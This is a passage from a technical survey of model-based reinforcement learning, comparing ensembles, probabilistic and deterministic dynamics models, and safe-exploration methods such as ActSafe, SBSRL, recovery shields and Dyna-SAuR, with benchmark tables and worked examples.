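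An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. If five networks had independent errors, the error in their average prediction would have a standard deviation of 1/√5 = 0.45. The best unfamiliar plan would then appear to be worth about 9.4, and the planner would keep the familiar one. But networks trained on similar data tend to share some errors. If half of the error variance were common to all five, the best unfamiliar plan would appear to be worth 10.5, and the planner would choose it again. Some methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward where the networks disagree. Lutter and colleagues mention two, MOReL and MOPO.

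### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) is the best-known early system of this kind. It fits a Gaussian process to the observed transitions. To predict a whole trial, it approximates the distribution over states at each step with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance (moment matching) and passes that Gaussian through the model to predict the next step. It then adjusts the policy to improve the expected result, tries the policy on the real system and refits the model.

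*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Its method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), begins with one trial of random actions, then trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions.

Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance v for every component of the change in state. For a single component with true value y, training minimises the average of

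(y − μ)²/v + log v.

A larger v shrinks the first term and raises the second, and the sum is smallest when v equals the typical squared error. The formula doesn't constrain v away from the training data. Chua and colleagues noticed that v sometimes fell to zero or grew towards infinity there, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values found in training.

To choose an action, PETS proposes many sequences of actions and predicts the result of each with 20 imagined copies of the robot, called particles. Each particle follows one of the five networks and draws its next state from that network's bell curve. In one version the particle switches to a random network at every step, and in the other it keeps the same network throughout, like the driver who draws the grip once per imagined future. A sequence's score is its total reward, averaged over the particles. The planner then proposes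 new sequences close to the best ones and scores those, repeating this several times. The robot carries out the first action of the final sequence and then plans again. After each trial, PETS adds the new data and retrains the networks.

The score does not penalize disagreement among the five networks, so plans with the same average reward score equally well, however much the networks disagree about them.

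Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed arm, and running with the half-cheetah, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane. On all four, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a model, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, a more efficient model-free method. A Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better on the cart and pole, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of data points, and it was not feasible to run on the other three tasks.

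### Which part of PETS helped?

A comparison with model-free methods can't show whether uncertainty was responsible for the saving. Chua and colleagues therefore ran the same planner with four kinds of model, which they ranked by final performance:

| Rank | Model | Each network outputs a variance | More than one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic ensemble | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Single probabilistic network | Yes | No |
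| 3 | Deterministic ensemble | No | Yes |
| 4 | Single deterministic network | No | No |

The probabilistic ensemble came first on every task except the cart and pole, and the single probabilistic network and the other ensemble were close behind, in that order. Their order is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, because the single network does not represent epistemic uncertainty, while disagreement within the ensemble it outranked measures it.

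The benefit of the variance is also surprising because, as Lutter and colleagues point out, most such experiments use deterministic simulators, where the correct variance is zero. They suggest two reasons why it helps. A lower limit on the variance blurs the predictions, so the planner can't rely on a small quirk of the model. A network of limited size can also give up precision at difficult states by predicting a larger variance there. If so, the variance shows where the model fits badly, although researchers usually call it randomness in the world.

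The spread of predictions also affects how far ahead it is useful to plan. On the half-cheetah, a deterministic model performed poorly when Chua and colleagues set the planning horizon too long, because its errors compounded. With a probabilistic model, the particles had spread so widely by the later steps that the choice of action hardly affected their average reward, so those steps had little influence on the plan. In a separate test, the team added noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. The probabilistic ensemble then performed better and more consistently than deterministic models, as one would expect when the dynamics are random.

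### Deterministic models with better training

Deterministic networks may have done badly in the PETS comparison partly because of how they were trained. Training usually compares each prediction with the next real state, but a planner feeds the model its own predictions, so errors can compound. If a quantity stays constant but the model raises it by 1% per step, the prediction after 100 steps is 2.7 times the true value. A *multi-step loss* runs the model on its own predictions for H steps during training and penalises the error at every step.

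Lutter and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: a cart and pole, a finger that spins an object, a ball in a cup, a two-legged walker and the humanoid. They recorded 500 episodes per task from a model-free agent at five stages of its training, fitted the models to this fixed dataset and used the models to plan. With one-step training, stochastic ensembles again outperformed deterministic ones. But deterministic ensembles trained with a multi-step loss did at least as well as the stochastic ones, except on the humanoid, where every model failed. The best value of H was only about three to five, though they planned 19 to 125 steps ahead.

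The difference was largest when they trained a model on one walker task and used it for another. The maximum reward is 1,000, and the last column shows the same planner with the simulator itself as its model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Deterministic ensemble | Stochastic ensemble | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Walking | 869 | 750 | 921 |
| Walking | Running | 504 | 301 | 590 |
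| Running | Standing | 865 | 669 | 968 |
| Standing | Running | 395 | 141 | 590 |

On a new task, which takes the walker into states that are rare in the training data, the models that had a variance from each network did worse than those without it. If that variance were a good warning about unfamiliar states, one might expect it to help most here.

Both arms of this comparison used ensembles of five networks, so it tests the effect of having each network output a bell curve instead of a single prediction. It does not test the value of epistemic uncertainty. It also does not isolate the effect of the output completely, because the stochastic networks kept one-step training. Lutter and colleagues had no straightforward way to extend the multi-step loss to them, since that requires passing a distribution through nonlinear dynamics. The data were also fixed and fairly plentiful, whereas an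 agent that starts from nothing knows least in its first few trials.

A separate test varied the number of networks. For deterministic models, using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-a-cup task and raised it by at most 20% on the others. Stochastic models gained more, on every task they could solve except the cart and pole. Using more than five networks added little, and a single network could still do the tasks, but with a lower reward. No ensemble completely prevented the planner from exploiting errors in the learned models, and it often predicted more reward than it got.

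Their results also cast doubt on prediction error as a way to choose a model. The ball-in-a-cup task worked only with a coarse time step of about 1/25 of a second, although the average squared error was roughly ten times higher than with a step of 1/50 of a second. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly matters for catching it, but the model must not predict that the ball passes through the cup.

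### When a single prediction is enough

*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* turns that observation into a method. Many agents learn a *value function* V(s), the total future reward they expect from state s. The model's only job is then to help estimate the average value of the next state, E[V(s′)]. If V is continuous, some single state ŝ has exactly that value:

V(ŝ) = E[V(s′)].

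A deterministic model that predicted ŝ would serve the agent as well as the full distribution. For this reason, *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) argues that a deterministic model is enough in environments with little randomness.

Voelcker and colleagues state in their appendix that their argument requires two conditions. The transitions must be deterministic or nearly so, with a single cluster of likely outcomes, and the state ŝ must lie close to the next state that the agent actually observed, because the method approximates V by a straight line around that state. The argument can fail if, for example, a car is equally likely to skid left, where the value is 10, or right, where it is −100. The average value is −45, and some state between the two has that value, but it is far from either outcome. A model trained on squared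 error would predict the midpoint between left and right, whose value could be anything. Voelcker and colleagues accept that their argument needs revisiting where randomness is crucial.

The method weights the squared error in each component of the state by the square of the slope of V in that direction, so errors in components that don't affect future reward add nothing to the loss. It was tested on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using MBPO, which trains a policy on short stretches of experience generated by the learned model. With smaller networks, policies trained using standard models could no longer keep the hopper upright, while performance with the weighted model barely fell. The weighted model also did far better with up to 15 irrelevant components added to the state, although with 20 neither method worked reliably.

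The weighted model was deterministic and the standard one was probabilistic, so they checked whether this difference alone explained the result. With small networks, plain deterministic models trained on squared error did outperform the probabilistic ones, but they became unstable in longer training. With many irrelevant components, the plain deterministic models failed too, so the weighting itself mattered. Every arm used an ensemble of seven networks, and Lutter and colleagues' main comparison also used ensembles in every arm. The appendix therefore supports dropping the output variance but doesn't show whether a single network would be enough. In results corrected after the discovery of a bug, the method matched MBPO on the larger benchmark's half-cheetah and walker tasks but was unstable on the ant, a four-legged robot.

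### Using disagreement to decide where to trust the model

An agent can also use its ensemble to decide where to use the model at all. Frauenknecht and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, start from the inequality

true return ≥ predicted return − C,

where the return is the discounted total reward of a policy and C limits how far exploitation can inflate the prediction. C grows with the worst mismatch between the model and the real dynamics in the region where the agent uses the model. It also grows with the length of the prediction, because an error at one step affects all later ones. With a constant mismatch and no discounting, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples C. The agent can keep C small by predicting only a few steps ahead, which makes its decisions short-sighted, or by using the model only in regions where it is accurate. It can't measure accuracy directly, so Frauenknecht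 and colleagues use the disagreement within the ensemble as a stand-in and stop an imagined trajectory when the disagreement becomes too large.

The trajectories can still drift within the trusted region, and switching networks at every step makes them more random than the real system. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop, a procedure to deal with both problems. In a one-dimensional example, one network predicts that a robot's next speed will be 1.0 m/s and another predicts 1.4 m/s, each with a noise variance of 0.04.

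Infoprop first fuses the two predictions into one estimate of the real dynamics, with mean μ̄ = 1.2 and noise variance V̄ = 0.04. The disagreement between the means has variance D = 0.2² = 0.04. Drawing from a randomly chosen network, as the older procedure does, would give a total variance of V̄ + D = 0.08, twice the estimated noise. Infoprop makes the same draw but treats it as a distorted reading of what the real robot would have done. Suppose the draw is 1.6. The correction is

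With K = V̄ / (V̄ + D) = 0.5, the corrected mean is μ̄ + K × (1.6 − μ̄) = 1.4, and the remaining variance is (1 − K) V̄ = 0.02.

Infoprop draws the next speed in the imagined trajectory from a bell curve with this mean and variance. Over many draws, the variance of the corrected speeds is 0.04, which matches the estimated noise without the disagreement. The remaining variance of 0.02 measures how uncertain the agent has become about what the real robot would do. Infoprop converts this remaining variance to an entropy and stops the trajectory if the entropy at one step or its running total exceeds a limit.

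Within the trusted region, the agent in effect trains on a single noisy model. Its uncertainty about the dynamics only determines where that region ends, so the distribution over dynamics does not directly shape the imagined future. This fits the result of Mania and colleagues that certainty equivalence does well when estimates are good. The region usually grows as the agent gathers data.

The procedure assumes that, within the trusted region, the networks are right on average and don't underestimate the noise, so it would miss an error common to all of them. It can also miss large disagreements between networks, because the remaining variance equals V̄D/(V̄ + D), which is always smaller than V̄. If two networks each predicted almost no noise, the remaining variance would be tiny even if their predictions differed widely. The overview lists other measures of epistemic uncertainty that would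 detect such a disagreement, based on how far the networks' distributions differ from one another or from their mixture.

Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Infoprop achieved the best results among methods of its type on common MuJoCo tasks, with much longer imagined trajectories than before. Their overview also describes an experiment with the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction. The group collected data on the robot, trained the policy in the learned model on a computing cluster and repeated the cycle. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model. That is impressive for so little data, but the overview is a position paper on the group's own work, and it doesn't report how the same method performs on this robot without the uncertainty checks. The trusted region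 can also help prevent failures while the robot is learning.

### World-model agents with one version of the dynamics

Two of the most prominent families of world-model agents do not use a distribution over dynamics. Both make predictions in a latent state, a compressed description that the agent learns. Zidan and colleagues credit the Dreamer series with showing that an agent can learn complex behaviour entirely from imagined experience, first in simple control tasks and later across diverse domains with one algorithm.

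Dreamer's latent state has two parts: a deterministic memory, which a recurrent network updates, and a random part, drawn at each step from a distribution that the network predicts. During real experience, the agent corrects the random part using its observations. In imagination, it draws the random part from the prediction alone and trains its policy on the resulting sequences. Dreamer has one set of dynamics weights, so in the usual terminology it is a stochastic point-estimate model.

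The random part of Dreamer's model can partly substitute for a distribution over dynamics. If Dreamer had trained on both dry and icy roads, it could sample "ice" once and remember it for the rest of an imagined trajectory. The road's condition would then be a hidden variable, and the agent would not need several sets of weights to represent it. An agent that had never driven on ice could not sample that possibility, and the design gives it no way to detect the omission.

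TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) uses a deterministic dynamics model, a network that takes the latent state and an action and returns a single next latent state. The agent learns this model by predicting rewards, values and its own future latent states, without reconstructing its observations. To act, it plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function for everything beyond them. It keeps several value networks and takes the lower of two estimates when it computes training targets, so some protection against overestimated values comes from outside the dynamics model.

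The success of these agents shows that high reward in simulation doesn't require epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics. Lutter and colleagues' ensembles could not learn a humanoid model that stayed stable over long predictions. They noted in 2021 that, as far as they knew, only DreamerV2 had done so, and they attributed this to far more data, continued learning and a recurrent latent state.

But in simulation, an agent can learn from its failures. If a policy exploits an error in the model, the agent tries the policy, gets a poor reward, adds the failure to its data and corrects the model. This loop limits exploitation without any estimate of uncertainty, as long as the failure is tolerable. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets the correction, and a robot may break before it does. We also can't learn much about rare failures from a high average reward. Frauenknecht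 and colleagues describe uncertainty in latent models as underexplored, and note that these models behave quite differently from models of measured physical quantities.

### Noise, averaging or knowledge of ignorance?

There is good evidence that ensembles raise reward, but much less that they do so by identifying where the learned dynamics are unreliable. Replacing one deterministic network with an ensemble of noisy ones makes the predictions noisier and lets the agent average over several networks. It also provides a measure of how much the networks disagree, which many agents never use.

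The PETS planner used only the average reward. Chua and colleagues compared several ways of carrying uncertainty forward. Each particle could keep one network or switch networks at every step, or the planner could approximate the particles' spread with a bell curve, or ignore the spread and follow the mean prediction. The choice among these methods mattered much less than the choice of model. Even switching networks rather than keeping one, which was decisive for the car on ice, made little difference on the four PETS tasks. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better predictions.

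Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, propose an explanation that involves no knowledge of ignorance. They ran MBPO on a simulated humanoid with a single network and with an ensemble of seven, each in a deterministic and a probabilistic version. The probabilistic ensemble did much better than the rest. Its average prediction error, however, was similar to that of the single deterministic network. What differed was the value function, which changed much less abruptly from one state to the next when the agent had trained with the ensemble. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

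|V(predicted state) − V(true state)| ≤ L × distance between the two states.

With a prediction error of 0.1, the value can be wrong by at most 10 if L is 100 and at most 0.5 if L is 5. According to this explanation, training on the ensemble's many slightly different next states makes the value function smoother.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by smoothing the value function directly, with a single deterministic model. One method limits how steep the value network can be anywhere, and the other penalises sharp changes near the predicted states. On five MuJoCo tasks, the single model with smoothing outperformed the probabilistic ensemble and needed less computing time. This is strong evidence against the claim that these tasks require an ensemble. The result doesn't cover agents that act on disagreement between the ensemble's models, and a value function that is too smooth can't represent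 a real, sudden drop in value.

Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, compared a wider range of models with one planner on six tasks. The scores below are average penalties on the three simplest tasks, so values closer to zero are better:

| Model | Pendulum | Inverted pendulum | Inverted double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | −425 | −280 | −66 |
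| Deterministic ensemble | −353 | −81 | −48 |
| Dropout network | −315 | −126 | −35 |
| Anchored ensemble | −408 | −290 | −59 |
| Gaussian process | −417 | −116 | −53 |

The dropout network switches off random connections to imitate draws from a posterior, and each network also outputs a variance. The dropout network scored highest on five of the six tasks, which Arcieri and colleagues take as support for modelling both kinds of uncertainty. Their deterministic ensemble also outperformed the single network on every task. On the hopper, for example, it scored −602 compared with −751.

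But the anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random starting point to approximate Bayesian inference, was hardly better than a single network, even though it was expected to give especially reliable uncertainty estimates. The models also differed in exploration and size. The single deterministic network explored at random, whereas every other model sought out actions with high epistemic uncertainty. The dropout network was two to four times as wide as the networks in the deterministic ensemble. The dropout network's lead could therefore come from its size, and the deterministic ensemble's advantage over the single network could come from better exploration. In the second case, uncertainty estimates would have helped by guiding data collection, since the planner itself used only mean predictions.

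Infoprop depends on disagreement most directly, because it uses disagreement to decide when to stop a trajectory. But it also fuses the networks' predictions into one estimate, and either change could account for its better results. To separate them, one could keep the fused predictions and stop the trajectories at random, with the same average length. If performance stayed the same, stopping where the model was unreliable would have added nothing.

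## Can a distribution keep an agent safe while it is still learning?

In a simulator, an agent can learn from its failures. A real car that learned this way would wreck itself, so its designer wants a limit that holds from the first trial. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning under such a limit. Let J_c(π, f) be the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f, and let f* be the true dynamics. The agent runs a policy πₙ in episode n and must satisfy

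J_c(πₙ, f*) ≤ d for every episode n,

although it doesn't know f*. Many methods for constrained problems promise only that the final policy will meet the limit.

The car approaching the bend shows how a distribution can help. At 9.9 m/s the car stops in time in all four cases, so the driver can take the bend safely without knowing which case is true. But the driver may learn nothing, because stopping from 9.9 m/s within 25 m takes a deceleration of 0.2g, which the tyres can deliver on ice as well as on a dry road. A driver who always brakes that gently never finds out that the road is dry, and never goes faster. Testing the brakes firmly on the straight is just as safe and could double the permissible speed. The agent therefore needs both a rule for staying safe while it is ignorant and a reason to learn more.

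### Pessimism about cost and a reason to explore

The usual design collects all the dynamics that are still plausible into a set F and requires

max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

If F contains the true dynamics, any policy that passes is safe. The probabilities only determine which candidates belong in F, and inside the set every candidate counts equally. In the car example, the three cases other than ice with the near obstacle have a total probability of 0.98. A driver who plans for the worst of those three drives at 12.5 m/s, with a 2% risk. Planning for the worst case within a sufficiently probable set is one way to satisfy a chance constraint.

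As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, build a full learning method on this design. Their model is a Gaussian process, with mean μₙ and standard deviation σₙ after n episodes. They require it to be well calibrated, which here means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μₙ(z) − f*(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for every component of the next state, every pair z of state and action, and every episode. The factor βₙ widens the error bands enough for them to hold everywhere at once. F contains the functions that have stayed inside the bands in every episode so far.

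ActSafe starts with a set of policies the designer already knows are safe, and at first it ignores the reward. It finds the combination of safe policy and plausible dynamics whose predicted path has the most uncertainty, measured by the sum of σₙ along the path, then runs that policy and updates the model. As the bands narrow, the worst-case cost of the safe policies falls, and neighbouring policies join the safe set once their worst-case cost is also within d. The search for uncertainty is optimistic because it assumes the plausible dynamics under which the agent would learn most, while the safety check is pessimistic. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set.

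The agent explores in a separate stage because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. Standard exploration methods favor actions that might themselves earn a high reward. They give the agent no reason to try an action like the brake test, which earns no reward but shows that other actions are safe.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies the limit and, after enough episodes, the policy comes within ε of the best one that safe expansion can reach. The number of episodes needed can be very large. The bound on it grows with the sixth power of the episode length and with 1/ε², so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The exact algorithm is also hard to run when states and actions are continuous. The practical version uses only the latest error bands and approximates the worst case with a technique from MOPO, which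 penalises uncertain predictions.

### Checking a finite number of possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the search for a worst case with a finite check. Its method, SBSRL, draws M complete functions f¹, …, fᴹ from the Gaussian process prior and requires

J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M.

Each sampled function represents one possible world that stays the same throughout an imagined episode, like a single draw of the road's grip. After each real episode, SBSRL moves any part of a sampled function that now lies outside the error bands to the nearest edge. If the bands contain the true function, this can only bring the samples closer to it.

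The safety proof needs at least one sample that differs from the true dynamics by no more than ζ in each component, everywhere. With D components, the prediction of the next state is then off by at most ζ√D. The real next state also varies randomly with standard deviation σ_w, and an error that is small compared with this noise barely changes the odds of what happens next. If one step can cost at most C_max and an episode has T steps, each such error changes the expected future cost by at most T C_max ζ√D / σ_w. Adding this up over T steps gives the margin

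Δ = ζ √D T² C_max / σ_w.

A policy whose cost is at most d − Δ in the close sample therefore has a cost of at most d in reality. The agent enforces the d − Δ limit in every sample, so it doesn't need to know which one is close.

SBSRL has no separate exploration stage. It considers only policies that pass the safety check and whose predicted paths have a total uncertainty above a threshold, and chooses the one with the highest reward under the mean model. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the threshold doesn't affect the choice. Once no safe policy reaches the threshold, the agent has little left to learn safely and stops exploring. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward.

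SBSRL's final policy is provably close to the best one that the agent can reach from its starting policies through small changes, without using an unsafe policy along the way. The agent cannot reach a better policy if every such path to it includes an unsafe one.

### How many samples does the proof need?

Let p be the probability that one random function is close enough to the truth. All M draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, and this is at most δ if M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − p). The proof uses a lower bound on p, exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)), which gives

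M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ))).

B limits how far the true dynamics can lie from the prior mean, in a measure that depends on the kernel. The number φ describes how rarely a random function stays within ζ of its mean everywhere: the probability is e^(−φ) for each component. D multiplies the exponent because all the components must be close at once. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and an illustrative φ of 2, the bound grows as follows:

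| State components D | Chance that one draw is close enough | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 444 |
| 4 | 0.000045 | about 66,000 |
| 7 | 0.000000025 | about 119 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because keeping the margin Δ small requires a very small ζ. With four state components, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Δ = 200,000ζ. A margin of 1 then requires a sample that matches the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. Hardly any random function is that close, so φ would be far larger than 2.

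The SBSRL team used 30 samples in its experiments with Gaussian processes, the same number as ActSafe, to keep the amount of computation comparable. The team describes the bound as a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer samples are enough in practice. It observed this on the tasks it tried, but the proof doesn't cover runs with so few samples.

The main experiments also differ from the theory by drawing each transition independently instead of keeping one function for the whole path. In the car example, drawing this way almost eliminated long slides on ice from the imagined futures. But when the team compared three sampling methods on a pendulum and on a cart and pole, neither the independent draws nor the fixed functions described by the theory produced any violations. The third method, which drew new functions from the posterior in every episode, exceeded the limit by a tiny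 amount on the cart and pole. On these tasks, as with PETS, it made little difference how the planner carried its uncertainty forward.

### The same method with only a mean model

Both teams also ran their method with the safety limit applied only to the mean prediction, a comparison missing from most of the experiments on reward. Over ten episodes of training on the pendulum and the cart and pole, ActSafe had no safety violations, while its mean-only version was unsafe. ActSafe's pessimism left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe methods. The SBSRL team found the same difference in safety on these tasks. Over five runs, SBSRL met the limit in every episode, while its mean-only version broke it in both tasks. Unlike ActSafe, SBSRL also came close to the best reward.

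A version of SBSRL with five neural networks extends the comparison to harder problems, including a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot. It estimates the future cost separately under each network and applies the limit to all five estimates, whereas the mean-only version averages them. The team ran the method 25 times on each of five tasks. The two versions earned similar rewards, but only the one with separate limits stayed safe in all runs. When the team varied the number of networks on one task, five were enough for safety, and adding more widened the safety margin but slightly reduced the reward.

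The team then tested both versions on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, and its input consisted of 45 numbers that included recent measurements and commands to allow for delays. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, but allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and always stayed within the limit. The mean-only version lost more energy in collisions while it learned.

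These results are better evidence for distributions than the higher rewards in the last section. Both versions use the same kind of model, so more accurate average predictions can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from knowing where the model is uncertain or just from being more cautious everywhere. An agent that plans right up to a limit will often cross it, and one using the mean model with a limit of, say, 0.8d might have stayed safe too. A fairer test would tune that margin on some tasks and apply it unchanged to others. If knowing where the model is uncertain helps, an agent with the fixed margin should cross the limit more where the model is least certain and give up reward unnecessarily where it is most certain.

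SBSRL's guarantee also allows individual accidents, because it limits only the expected cost. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. If δ = 0.05, there is up to a 10% chance that it exceeds the limit in at least one episode. The SBSRL paper leaves limits on each individual state to future work.

### Where does the first safe policy come from?

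Both proofs assume knowledge that the agent can't get from its own safe experience. The designer must supply a kernel and a bound B that define a class containing the true dynamics. For SBSRL, the designer must also be sure that at least one policy satisfies the limit, with some margin, under every member of the initial class. There may be no such policy if B is too large, but if B is too small, the class may exclude the true dynamics, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. ActSafe also needs at least one safe policy to start with. In the bend example, 9.9 m/s was a safe starting speed only because the driver knew the grip couldn't be lower than 0.2.

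A newly initialised neural network provides no such assurance, so both teams collect data before the safe phase begins. For the race car, they used 25,000 transitions recorded from a controller that was safe but performed poorly. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe starts with 200,000 warm-up steps in which unsafe behaviour is not penalised. These steps make up under 5% of all its data, and ActSafe compares them to collecting data under supervision.

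After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less often than three other methods on navigation tasks from the Safety-Gym benchmark. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, a 2022 paper by As and other colleagues, introduced one of the three, LAMBDA. LAMBDA also plans for unfavourable dynamics that its model still considers plausible, but it pursues reward from the start and does nothing specifically to enlarge the set of safe policies. It earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had a much higher constraint cost. LAMBDA still broke the limit in this experiment even though it used a distribution over dynamics, so having such a distribution is not enough to keep an agent safe while it is learning.

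### Shields that check each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that checks single actions, whereas ActSafe and SBSRL check whole policies. Its *shield* is a program that intercepts the learned policy's actions before they reach the robot and replaces any that could lead to failure. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region of states within which that controller can keep the system indefinitely.

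When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then switched to the backup. A Gaussian process gives a bell curve for each future state, and the shield passes the mean and variance from step to step, as PILCO does. Around each mean, the shield draws an ellipsoid large enough to contain the true state with high probability. The robot takes the proposed action if all the ellipsoids avoid unsafe states and the last one lies entirely inside the backup's region; otherwise, the backup takes over.

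This gives a chance constraint on the whole trajectory. If each check has a failure probability of at most 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9, because the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.1. Calculating the ellipsoids by formula also avoids the large number of simulations an agent would otherwise need. To establish with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure for every action it checks.

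Goodall and Belardinelli compare the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that learn without a model and limit the expected cost. Each cell gives the average reward and the probability of a safe episode at the end of training, for four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a target speed | 30.7; 1.00 | 152.0; 0.98 | 171.0; 0.81 |
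| Mountain car | 91.3; 1.00 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.88 |
| Navigation, harder obstacle | 22.9; 1.00 | 15.3; 0.94 | 34.2; 0.00 |
| Hopper | 1,000; 1.00 | 1,005; 0.98 | 624; 0.00 |

The shielded agent was perfectly safe at the end of training on all ten tasks, but it violated the constraints before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. The proof assumes a calibrated model, so it doesn't cover this early period, when an agent most needs protection. The hopper's score is also misleading, because the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller controlled the robot throughout and only kept it upright. Goodall and Belardinelli say that performance depends on the quality of the backup and the size of its verified region, and that finding a large enough region is still an open problem for complex robots.

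### A filter that also avoids the unknown

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs no backup controller, only a definition of failure and some initial data. It trains an ensemble model on the data and uses the Infoprop measure of uncertainty to mark the region where the model is reliable. Then it trains a *safety filter*, a second policy that limits the actions available to the main one. The filter gets a reward of 1 for each imagined step in which the robot is safe and the model is reliable. If the robot fails or the model becomes too uncertain, the imagined run ends with a large penalty.

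When the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number u, whose sign determines which side of a threshold is allowed. For positive u, the threshold is 2u − 1. If u is 0.75, the robot may only take actions of 0.5 or more, so the filter changes a proposed action of 0.2 to 0.5. If u is 0.25, the threshold is −0.5 and three quarters of the range is available. A small penalty on the size of u keeps the filter from being stricter than necessary. The filtered policy then collects new data on the real system, the reliable region grows, and the next filter can allow more actions.

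On a cart and pole that had to reach a goal near its physical limits, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten runs. On this task and on a two-legged walker with 17 state components, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian, Infoprop without a filter, and an earlier method that learns its filter by interacting directly with a simulator. These counts exclude failures in the initial data. Infoprop without a filter earned the most reward on both tasks. The walker's performance also stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that Dyna-SAuR struggles to expand the reliable region when there are many state components.

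Dyna-SAuR starts with less knowledge than Goodall and Belardinelli's shield and has a weaker guarantee. A filter that is safe in the model is safe in reality only if the model is accurate where the ensemble agrees. The comparison with Infoprop removes the whole filter, so it doesn't show how many failures the agent prevented by avoiding uncertain regions. To find out, one could train the same filter to avoid only predicted failures.

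### Is precise modelling worth the effort?

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, object that methods built around model uncertainty may waste resources on precise modelling where learning a policy directly would be enough. Their agent, SPOWL, uses the deterministic latent dynamics of TD-MPC2, so it has one version of the dynamics, and it also trains a policy to keep costs close to zero. At each step it plans three steps ahead and takes the plan's first action only if it expects that action to bring at least as much reward as the policy's action and no more cost. SPOWL can therefore fall back on the policy where the model is poor. On the tasks where they measured this, planning supplied more than 60% of the actions.

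They also criticise fixed cost limits inside the planner. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the predicted long-term cost of almost every plan is high. A strict limit rules out nearly every plan and the agent stops learning, while a loose one allows many violations. SPOWL instead searches for plans that match or beat its current policy on both reward and cost, so its safety standard rises as the policy improves.

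After five million steps, Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, a safe agent from the Dreamer family. The cells give reward and cost per episode:

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 26.9; 1.5 | 27.5; 52.3 | 12.0; 10.3 |
| Point robot, harder course | 13.7; 4.8 | 27.4; 179.0 | 5.2; 0 |
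| Four-legged ant | 38.9; 2.0 | 61.0; 70.9 | 0.2; 0 |

An agent with a single dynamics model can thus end up with low costs and useful rewards. But SPOWL still uses an ensemble of networks to predict costs, and takes the highest of their immediate cost estimates when it evaluates a plan. Versions with a single cost network did worse. This suggests that an agent may need some protection against errors in its cost predictions even if it doesn't represent uncertainty about the dynamics.

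SPOWL is also much less safe during training than at the end. On the easier point-robot course, its cost averaged 0.0133 per step over training, lower than TD-MPC2's 0.0515. SPOWL's total over five million steps was still about 66,500 units of cost, whereas its final policy incurs 1.5 per episode. Latyshev and colleagues name early violations as the most notable limitation of their method. Their objection is therefore strongest where the agent can train in a simulator and only the final policy has to be safe.

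## How can an agent infer constraints it was never told?

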